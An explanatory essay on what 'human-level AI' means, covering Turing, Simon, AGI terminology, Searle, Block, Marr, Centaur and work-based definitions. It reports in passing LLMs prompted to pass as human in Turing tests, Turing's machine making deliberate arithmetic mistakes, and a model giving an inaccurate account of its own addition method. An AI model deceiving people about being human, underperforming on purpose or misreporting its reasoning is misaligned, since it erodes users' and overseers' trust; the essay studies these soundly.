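# Defining human-level AI: what a machine must match, and why there is no agreed standard

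## What does "human-level AI" mean?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do approximately everything a human can do. This definition follows AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI. Early researchers made human-level AI the goal of their field, and forecasters have tried for more than sixty years to predict when it will arrive. Many people use the phrase interchangeably with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI that can handle a wide range of tasks. There is no agreed standard for deciding whether a system has reached human level.

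Human-level AI is hard to test for, and AI Impacts lists several problems. Machines might replace every hairdresser by giving haircuts that are slightly worse in some respects but very cheap. If that does not count as doing what hairdressers do, then machines could take every job without reaching human level. If it does count, someone has to decide how much worse the haircuts can be. Customer preference cannot set that limit, because ordinary machines such as knitting machines already make things that buyers prefer to handmade ones, and they are not considered human-level. The opposite problem arises with waiters, because a few diners may always want a person to bring their food. Machines might then never take over the whole occupation, however well they do the job.

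Uneven skill also complicates the definition. A machine at least as good as a person at everything would in practice be far better at many things, so the first system to meet the definition might look superhuman. A looser definition would require only that the machine be worth as much as a person overall. AI Impacts rejects this because companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, so a microscope might count as superhuman. It keeps the strict definition but warns that the consequences people predict from human-level AI may appear before any system technically qualifies, which matters for forecasts.

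John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, did not think this kind of vagueness was a fault. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he argued that many useful concepts have no exact edges, and gave Mount Everest as an example. For many rocks, there is no fact about whether they belong to the mountain, yet Hillary and Tenzing certainly climbed it in 1953. McCarthy thought it a waste of time to define such concepts precisely. But without an exact edge, it is hard to forecast when AI will reach human level, just as it is hard to say at what minute Hillary first set foot on Everest.

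### Models, agents, benchmarks and narrow AI

Most of the AI systems now under debate are built around a *model*, a program that gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. A language model takes in text and produces text. An *agent* is roughly a model with tools and a goal, so that it can search the web, run code or send an email and then decide what to do next. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of the term. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's wording is about the result and Anthropic's is about who directs the work, and definitions of human-level AI differ in the same way.

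A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It lets researchers compare systems with each other and, if people have taken the same test, with people. Whoever picks the scoring rule makes some decisions along the way. Lassiter and Bent reproduce a common measure for agents that have to find their way through an unfamiliar space:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of trials, Sᵢ is 1 if the agent reached the goal on trial i and 0 otherwise, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the length of the route the agent took. An agent that always reaches the goal but travels twice as far as necessary scores 0.5, as does one that takes the shortest route on half the trials and gets lost on the rest. Anyone who adopts the formula accepts that these two agents are equally good at finding their way, which is a matter of opinion.

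*Narrow AI* means a system that is good at one kind of task and no use outside it. One example is MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and suggested treatments. *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) reports that MYCIN did better than medical students or practising doctors as long as its users respected its limits. Those limits were severe, because the program could represent bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, hospitals, death or events that unfold over time.

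Combining many narrow programs may not produce a general one. In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, imagined a "Kludge AI" that combines the best narrow programs of the day and is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. MIRI admits that nearly everybody is similarly poor or middling at most things and far above average at only a few. But the kludge might lack the ability to take on more or less arbitrary problems in unfamiliar surroundings and to apply what it learned in one field to another. On this view, a long list of accomplishments is some evidence of generality, but not very strong evidence, because developers could have added a separate program for each one.

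### How the terms arose

The comparison with people is older than any of these terms. McCarthy credited the mathematician Alan Turing with the first scientific discussion of human-level machine intelligence, in a 1947 lecture. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a timeline of wordings from Turing to 2025, includes a line from that lecture about the ACE, a computer Turing was designing. Turing said the machine could "do any job that could be done by a human computer", in a ten-thousandth of the time. A human computer was then a person employed to do calculations, so this sentence compares the machine with people in one occupation, though it is easy to misread as a claim about everything people do.

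Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the first AI researchers, wrote in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960) that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Later writers often date the line to 1965, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reread the passage and found that Simon expected people to keep much of the work. Simon was reasoning from comparative advantage, the principle that each party ends up doing what it is relatively best at, even if the other could do everything better. He expected machines to take the tasks where their lead was largest, leaving people with jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment on rough ground, some unstructured problem solving, and face-to-face service.

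Muehlhauser concludes that it is not so clear Simon meant anything like human-level AI. That seems a little generous. Comparative advantage affects who does the work, but Simon's sentence makes no exceptions about what the machines would be able to do. It reads best as predicting that machines would reach human-level ability, without predicting that they would replace humans. Many later definitions do not allow for that combination.

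Other standards appeared soon after. According to *Life* magazine in 1970, Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, predicted that a machine with the general intelligence of "an average human being" was three to eight years away, and that it would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists about systems with intelligence at "adult human level", 27% of those who answered expected such systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. The word "adult" rules out a comparison with children but doesn't specify which adult a machine must match, or at which tasks.

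In *Eye on the Prize*, Nils Nilsson (1995) describes a shift away from programs with people's general problem-solving abilities and towards "performance programs" that were competent in one specialised area. McCarthy (2004) wrote that AI as an industrial technology with limited goals began in the 1970s, and he doubted that much of the short-term work was on any path to human-level AI. Both men reserved the term "human-level AI" for the original goal of general ability. For McCarthy, it meant programs that match people at solving problems and at reaching their goals in the world. Nilsson defined it in terms of the jobs that people are paid to do, a proposal that MIRI preferred to the alternatives.

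The term "strong AI" has acquired two meanings. The philosopher John Searle introduced it in 1980 for the claim, which he rejected, that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used it for machines with the full range of human intelligence, in contrast to "narrow" AI.

The term AGI has two origins. Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, used it in 1997 in a conference paper about future weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, but AI researchers took no notice. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. They had to be able to run a mine, fly an aircraft or plan a battle, but did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. These abilities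 mattered because a war machine that needs no people can go into action without delay or resistance.

Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. "Strong AI" already had Searle's meaning, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insulting label for systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term but preferred it to the alternatives. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

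Only one of the two coinages compares machines with people. Gubrud measured machines against the human brain and against duties that people perform. The definition from Goertzel and Pennachin's book, as *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* quotes it, covers systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve new ones. MIRI and many others nevertheless treat AGI and Nilsson's human-level AI as the same thing.

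Researchers disagree about which term to use. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed in 2022 to replace "AGI" with "human-level AI", arguing that human intelligence is itself very specialised. Goertzel accepts that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, but keeps "general" because some systems are more general than others. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom avoided both terms in an expert survey published in 2014. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" so that the questionnaire would not seem to belong to any particular camp.

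### "Human-equivalent": a whole mind or a single skill

Gubrud also wrote of "human-equivalent AI", by which he meant a whole mind that could help design new technology and then improve itself. In 2011, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, applied the adjective to much narrower systems. In a passage that *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* quotes, they say that existing algorithms with "human-equivalent or -superior performance" are each competent only in a single, restricted domain. Such programs were common by 2011, and MYCIN had arguably been one in 1974, but none was human-equivalent in Gubrud's sense. A report of "human-equivalent performance" is therefore of little use unless the reader knows what the system was doing.

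"Human-level" can also refer to computing power. Gubrud cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 extrapolation that computers would equal human brains "on a per-cost basis" within a few decades. This compares how much computing power a given sum of money buys. It doesn't imply equal ability, because a computer as powerful as a brain still needs a program. McCarthy held that the computers of the late 1970s were already fast enough for intelligence, but that nobody knew how to program them. If he was right, processor prices are of little use in predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

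### Five choices in any definition

Suppose a program reads and writes text, has no camera, microphone or body, and does legal work as well as a first-rate lawyer. Whether it is human-level depends on five things, none of which is a fact about the program.

One question is whether to judge process or performance. Under a performance definition, only the program's contracts and briefs matter, and they are excellent. A process definition also requires the program to produce them the way a lawyer's mind would, which good briefs alone cannot show. McCarthy saw two routes to human-level AI, simulating the human intellect or studying the problems that the world presents and writing programs to solve them, and expected both to succeed eventually. Under a performance definition, it does not matter which route is used.

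The range of tasks matters at least as much. The program passes if only legal tasks count, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky could have called it human-equivalent on that basis, but it fails if the range includes every task people do, because it can't, for example, fix a leaking pipe.

Whether the program counts as human-level also depends on which people it is compared with. It easily beats the average adult, who has never drafted a lease, but it may well lose to the leading specialist in shipping insurance.

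If the program costs a hundred times what a lawyer would charge for each contract, it may still qualify under the reading AI Impacts calls human-level "at any cost", but no law firm will employ fewer people because of it.

The program cannot look over a dented car or hear a witness hesitate. These gaps disqualify it as human-level AI only if the definition goes beyond text to include seeing, hearing and moving.

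Two possible answers to each choice would be enough to produce 32 definitions, and most of these choices have more than two. The best-known definitions leave many of them open.

| Wording | Process or performance | Tasks | People | Cost | Senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | Performance | Any work | "A man" | Open | Open |
| Gubrud | Performance, plus brain-like complexity and speed | Nearly any industrial or military operation that needs intelligence | No group named | Open | Open |
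| Goertzel and Pennachin's book | Performance, plus self-understanding | A variety of complex problems, including new ones | None | Open | Open |
| McCarthy | Performance | Solving problems and achieving goals in the world | "Humans" | Open | Open |
| AI Impacts | Performance | Approximately everything | "A human" | Both readings allowed | Open |

Nobody in the table specifies a particular group of people or set of senses, and only AI Impacts mentions cost. Two forecasters could therefore use the same definition, agree about every future technical development, and still give different dates, because one is waiting for the machine to exist and the other for its price to fall. AI Impacts thought the time between the two would be hard to estimate.

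## Must it think the way people do?

How a machine works is separate from how much it can do. A program can reach the right answer by a method no person would use, or copy a person's method and still achieve little. Classifying systems by both method and ability therefore gives four kinds.

| | Wide range of tasks | One task or a few |
|---|---|---|
| Works much as people do | None yet | General Problem Solver |
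| Works in other ways | Large language models such as GPT-5 | Deep Blue |

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining up to 200 million positions a second, which no grandmaster does. The General Problem Solver, a program from the late 1950s, worked through logic puzzles in roughly the steps a student takes. Large language models write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject, at least partly by methods that people aren't taught in school.

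A performance definition considers only what a machine can do, so a language model qualifies once it does enough things well enough. A process definition also requires the machine to think the way people do, and no machine yet meets both requirements. Someone who cared about process but not range could say that human-equivalent thinking arrived around 1960.

### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it within a page. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, it would take an opinion poll to find it, which Turing thought absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which a man and a woman, both out of sight, answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to mislead the interrogator about which of them is which, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the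 man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

Popular accounts often say instead that a machine passes if it fools 30% of interrogators in five minutes. That number comes from a forecast in the same paper, where Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction was never part of the criterion.

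The interrogator sees only text, so the machine's appearance and method both stay hidden. Turing had described an earlier game of this kind in a 1948 report. It used chess because players can send their moves in writing. According to *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026), the imitation game tests only the product of a machine's internal search.

Turing saw that the imitation game could be unfair to machines. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so unlike human thought that it loses the game. A man who tried to pass for a machine would also lose, because his arithmetic would be slow and full of mistakes. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not worry anyone if a machine can play the game well anyway. On this view, passing is enough to show intelligence, but a machine that fails may still be intelligent.

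The game also rewards resemblance to people, which is different from ability. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about 30 seconds receives the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing later explains that a machine built for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose. It is strange for a test of ability to reward deliberate mistakes, and this matters for interpreting the results once machines began to pass.

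### Language models pass

Good evidence that a program could pass the Turing test came in 2025 from two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego. In their study, published as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to pick the person. The players were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

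Some programs received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, with some background about the game. Others also received a persona, which told them to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows a small set of hand-written rules. Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with new participants and a 15-minute limit. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then.

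| Program | Interrogators chose it as the human (5 minutes) | The same (15 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

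If interrogators could not tell a program from a human, each program would win half the time. GPT-4.5 with its persona won almost three games in four, so people found it more convincing than the human beside it. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators weren't simply guessing.

The result is solid evidence that language models can stand in for a person in a short conversation, but the table shows why it is much weaker evidence about intelligence. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without giving it any new ability to reason. GPT-4o, which can write working software, did no better than ELIZA, which only rearranges the user's sentences and produces stock replies. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came from noticing that one of the two they were questioning did not know something any AI should.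 Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

Jones and Bergen argue against the idea that the programs won by superficial tricks. A program might lose for a superficial reason, such as sounding like a customer service bot, but to win it has to seem more human than a real person who is also trying to seem human. This is a fair defence of the result as a measure of imitation, but it doesn't show whether the same program could do a lawyer's job.

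Other versions of the test have given mixed results. Jones and Bergen report that in earlier three-party tests, people identified older language models more than 90% of the time. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a program. Those who met a program recognised it 60% of the time. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) chose its contestant by asking commercial chatbots whether they were bots and rejecting any that admitted it. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into three-minute group chats of four and found that participants still sometimes took models for people.

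Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail in Finnish because the training data contains much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions, in response to a common complaint that the researchers' persona partly explained the result of the American study. In 36 games, 17 judges picked the human, 16 picked the program and 3 were undecided. With so few games, the true rate could still be as high as two correct judges in three. The judges' reasons are perhaps more informative than the score. Many took colloquial language as a sign of a human author, and those judgements were wrong more often than right.

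### Checking a program against spoken thoughts

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted a program that solved problems the way people do, and a way to check that it did. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS) in the late 1950s. It used a method they called means-ends analysis, in which the program compared its present state with the goal, found the most important difference, and looked for an action that reduced differences of that kind. If something prevented the action, removing the obstacle became a new goal. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a father who has to get his son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, which a car can reduce. But the car won't start because it needs a new battery, so the father now has to find a garage.

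To test their program GPS, Newell and Simon asked students to think aloud while solving puzzles in symbolic logic, which involved turning one string of symbols into another with a fixed set of rules. They then compared a transcript of the student's remarks with a printout of the program's steps on the same puzzle. *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought* (1961) reports that the two often pursued the same goals in the same order. It also reports mismatches, including a point where the student looked back and called an earlier step a mistake, which GPS had no way of doing.

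This is a far stricter standard than Turing's. A machine that solved every puzzle instantly would fail it, and so would one that made different mistakes from the student's. But many different programs could produce much the same list of steps, so a match with one transcript proves little about what went on in the student's head. Newell and Simon could answer that each extra kind of evidence, such as timing, errors or eye movements, rules out more rival programs. That is a good reply in principle, although it means the match is never complete.

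People may also be wrong about their own thinking. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected experiments in which people confidently gave false reasons for their choices. Simon and Anders Ericsson later defended thinking aloud, arguing that remarks made during a task are more reliable than explanations given afterwards.

The General Problem Solver (GPS) copied a human method but could not handle the range of problems that people can. For each new type of problem, a person had to specify the possible states, the differences that mattered and the actions that would reduce them.

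### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that performance is not enough comes from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and Searle answers by matching the shapes of the symbols against the rules and copying out the symbols they prescribe. The answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, but Searle doesn't understand a word of the conversation. Searle argues that a computer running a program does nothing more than this, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

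The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, like a processor in a computer, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, and that he would then be the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese.

That answer is weaker than it looks. Suppose someone asks the man who has memorised the rules whether he understands Chinese. He says no when asked in English, but when asked in Chinese he says yes and goes on to discuss his childhood in Chengdu, which the English speaker knows nothing about. There seem to be two sets of memories and opinions in one head, and the denial in English is evidence about only one of them. This doesn't prove that the second set involves real understanding, but Searle needs a reason beyond the story itself to say that it doesn't.

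Searle's argument supports a process definition less than people tend to assume. He considered a program that reproduces every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker, and held that it would not understand Chinese either. He thought understanding depends on the brain's physical causal powers. If he is right, GPS would not gain understanding by matching a student's every step, because it would still be a program. He did not dispute that a program could match human performance, since his thought experiment depends on the room giving perfect answers. Someone can therefore accept his whole argument and still expect machines to do all human work by a certain date.

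### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block found a different way to separate performance from intelligence. His 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* imagines a team of programmers who write down every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. When the judge types again, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

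This machine would pass any test of an hour or less. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares it with a man who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, so the brilliance of his chess is theirs. McCarthy and the mathematician Claude Shannon had sketched the same kind of machine in 1956.

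Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, calls memorisation the best argument against judging intelligence by behaviour in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015). He also has the best answer to it, which depends on the size of the list. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, starts from an estimate that English carries about five bits of information per word. Each extra word from the judge therefore multiplies the number of plausible conversations by about 2⁵, or 32. The growth is exponential:

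number of branches ≈ 32ⁿ, where n is the number of words the judge has used

Nobody could build Block's machine, even with every particle in the universe. Physicists' estimates suggest that the observable universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits, which Shieber generously rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. The machine's list would exceed even that after roughly 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. In a full hour at 200 words a minute, with the judge talking half the time, the judge would use 6,000 words, and the list would need about 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ branches.

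The same sum also applies to real systems. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, or about 6.5 trillion bits if each takes 16. By the judge's ninth word, there are more plausible conversations than the model has bits, so Llama was not looking up whole conversations during its 15 minutes in Jones and Bergen's experiment.

Shieber's reply has a gap, though, because his proof treats the test as a random sample of everything a judge could say. If a machine gives sensible answers in at least three quarters of 1,000 such samples, the chance that it could handle less than half of all possible conversations is about 1 in 10²⁷. Real judges instead ask common questions about things like the weekend and the weather, so a machine with good stock answers could get further with them than the calculation implies. Judges also do not always go by whether the answers make sense. In Jones and Bergen's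 experiment, many of the people who took ELIZA for the human did so because it did not behave as they expected an AI to, including one who thought an AI would not be so rude.

Block anticipated the objection that his machine would be impossibly large, but it didn't much trouble him. His claim was about what the word "intelligent" means, and an impossible machine can still be a counterexample to a definition. Shieber accepts the logic but adds that any machine that could actually exist, and that passed enough tests, would have to be doing something other than reciting. Shieber's point is the one that matters for dating the arrival of human-level AI.

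*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's argument on other grounds, holding that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence. Most of those who discuss the example have agreed with Block that the machine is not intelligent.

Even if Block is right, a machine does not have to think as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He rules out only one kind of process, reciting other people's answers. That requirement is much weaker than Newell and Simon's, and a language model could meet it without resembling a human mind at all.

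### What a system computes and how it computes it

"Thinking the way people do" can mean several things, and a distinction by the neuroscientist David Marr helps to separate them. In *Vision* (1982), Marr argued that any system that handles information can be described at three levels. The first is what the system computes and why, the second is how it represents the information and what steps it follows, and the third is its physical machinery. Marr's example was a cash register, which computes addition because that is the right way to combine prices. It might represent the prices in decimal or binary, and add the digits from right to left or in some other order. It might be made of gears or transistors.

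A performance definition concerns only what a system computes. The General Problem Solver (GPS) was an attempt to also match the steps people take. Searle's requirement concerns the machinery, and no ordinary computer can meet it.

A language model can get the same result as a schoolchild by different steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. A child learns to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1. The model works along two paths at once. One produces a rough estimate of the total, with internal activity that corresponds to "near 36 plus near 60" and then to "the sum is near 92". The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. Only one number close to 92 ends in 5, and the model prints 95.

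The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the internal activity for this longer exchange and found the same two paths as before, with no sign of carrying. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to add in a different way. Like the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, it gave its explanation after the fact. A researcher who used Newell and Simon's method and compared the model's account with a student's would have concluded that the two add in the same way.

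The part of the model that handles "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in many other contexts. One was a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict that a measurement starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. Another was predicting the year of a journal article from its volume number. When the researchers swapped this part for the one that handles two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the original part was doing the sum. So the model's method is unfamiliar, but it isn't a list of memorised answers.

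This evidence has limits. Lindsey and colleagues say their technique gives a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captures a small fraction of what the model does. The swapping experiments on the original model are important because the technique studies a simplified copy. Some of their other examples do resemble human methods. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, much as a person would. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, it picked out a possible rhyme before starting the second line. A single system can evidently work much like a person on one task and very differently on another, so "human-like process" may not be a property that a whole system either has or lacks.

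### Human thought without human range

Some researchers built on GPS by trying to design one fixed set of mechanisms that would account for all human thought. Psychologists call such a design a cognitive architecture. Newell developed Soar in the 1980s with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, and in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) he presented it as a candidate theory of the whole mind.

Soar stores its knowledge as rules of the form "if this is the situation, consider doing that". In each cycle, every rule that fits the situation applies, and the program then chooses one action. If the rules don't settle the choice, Soar reaches what its designers call an impasse. It works on resolving the impasse as a separate goal and saves the result as a new rule, so it can act at once the next time the same situation comes up. This gives a simple explanation of why people get faster with practice,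 and why the gains are large at first and then shrink.

Soar also did useful work. In a 1997 military exercise, a version called TacAir-Soar used more than 5,000 rules to fly simulated aircraft on several hundred missions. But people had to write those rules, which were all about flying military aircraft, and they would have had to write thousands more for another occupation. Defenders of the approach can say that human experts also need years to acquire their knowledge, and that a lack of knowledge is not a flaw in the architecture. People, however, pick up most of their knowledge without anyone programming it into them, and Soar never did that on anything like the same scale.

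Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) started from the opposite end in *Centaur*, published in *Nature* in 2025, with a language model that could already do a wide range of tasks. They collected 160 psychology experiments, including gambling games, memory tests and puzzles about categories, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. They wrote each experiment out as text, with the instructions and every choice the person made, and trained a version of Meta's Llama model to predict the next choice. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts what a person will do, including the mistakes.

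The researchers tested Centaur on people whose data they had held back from training. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, compared with about 57% for psychologists' specialised models of particular experiments and about 56% for Llama without the extra training. (These percentages are converted from the error scores in the *Nature* paper.) Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where they could be compared. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task or gave it a kind of task that was not in the training data. Its internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing similar tasks better than before the extra training, although it had not been trained on brain scans.

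Critics doubt that any of this makes Centaur a model of how people think. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and several colleagues called their response *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory*. *Science* reported in 2025 that when Bowers's group gave Centaur a test of short-term memory, it recalled 256 digits, while people manage about seven. It would also give reaction times of a thousandth of a second. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to give the same answer every time. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur largely went on predicting the original participants' choices, which suggests that it was relying more on patterns in the answers than on understanding the task.

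The best defence of Centaur is that it can help researchers find a theory, even if it is not one itself. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and a simple model of decision-making got wrong, then used them to improve the simple model until it predicted about as well as Centaur. That use seems reasonable. In Marr's terms, though, Centaur matches what people choose, and there is little evidence that it follows the same steps to reach those choices. It is closer to a contestant in the imitation game than to the General Problem Solver, because its score depends on producing human-looking output.

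### Why forecasters look at performance

Forecasters have mostly chosen performance definitions, for good practical reasons. People can check whether a machine has done a piece of work, so they can tell whether a forecast about it was right. The consequences that make the forecast interesting also follow from performance. If a program drafts leases as well as a lawyer and for less money, law firms will hire fewer lawyers however the program works. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* explicitly counts capabilities and ignores processes, and those who argued in 2026 that AI is already human-level mostly relied on what the systems can do.

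A process definition would also be very hard to apply. Anthropic says that its developers do not understand how its models do most of what they do. Psychologists do not agree on how people do these things either, so there is no settled human process to compare a machine with. A forecaster who adopted such a definition could not tell whether human-level AI had arrived until researchers understood both.

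How a system works still matters for predicting what it will do on untested tasks. A person who passes a law exam can normally also follow a client's story and notice when a document is missing, because the same mind does all of it. It is risky to assume the same of a machine that passed the exam in some other way. Segersven and Henttonen mention a test with rock climbers in which a language model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear.

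The addition example shows how knowing a machine's method can help in testing it. A child who forgets to carry will say that 36 and 59 make 85, but won't make that mistake with 31 and 52, which needs no carrying. A program that combines a rough estimate with a final digit could be ten out on either sum if its estimate drifts. A teacher who tested the program only on sums that children find hard would miss its errors on the easier ones.

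How a machine works may also affect whether it understands anything, as Searle thought, and whether it can suffer. Behaviour is a poorer guide to suffering than to intelligence. Block points out that it is hard to see how anything could fake intelligence perfectly without having it, and he needed his enormous list to produce an example. Pain is much easier to fake. A good actor can show every sign of it while feeling none, and a sufficiently stoical person can be in agony without showing it. A language model trained on millions of human descriptions of pain could write a moving account of its own, but this would be weak evidence that it felt any. Whether people owe such a machine anything could depend on how it works inside, even if it does every job as well as they do.

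## Which tasks must it do, and at what cost?

Anyone who judges machines by performance still has to decide which tasks matter. Many forecasters have chosen paid work. People already sort it into occupations, put a price on it and judge how well it is done, so there is plenty of evidence to check a forecast against. But the best-known definitions based on work differ in how much of it a machine must do, how well and how cheaply, so a system could satisfy one long before another.

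### Definitions based on work

Nilsson proposed an "employment test" in 2005 to replace the Turing test. As quoted in *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, AI programs pass if they can "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do "acceptably". The sample of jobs in one of his lectures includes convention planners, housekeeping cleaners, receptionists, financial examiners and computer programmers, so he was not thinking only of office work.

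MIRI ranked the employment test as harder than the coffee test and the robot college student test. In the coffee test, which grew out of a remark by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In Goertzel's robot college student test, a machine has to enrol at a university, take classes as people do and get a degree. MIRI's ranking makes sense if passing the employment test means doing every job. But Nilsson's fraction has been above zero since electronic computers replaced the human computers Turing wrote about, so his proposal works better as a measure of progress than as a pass-or-fail test.

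Nilsson wanted researchers to build "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any job, as people do. His test doesn't check for this, because ten thousand separate programs, each built for one occupation, would get a perfect score.

In their 2012-13 survey, Müller and Bostrom introduced high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine intelligence that can handle "most human professions" at least as well as "a typical human". They wanted to define it by what a system can do, without relying on the idea of a general human level. The definition doesn't mention cost.

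In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues kept the term HLMI for a new survey but changed its meaning. They defined HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". In the full wording, which AI Impacts gives, they told respondents to ignore aspects of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as "being accepted as a jury member", and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

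Grace and her colleagues asked other respondents about full automation of labour, the point at which unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The experts expected this decades later than HLMI, even though machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quoted this wording when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said that the model probably marked the onset of AGI. OpenAI has not always used this definition. In 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields", which is a much easier standard to meet.

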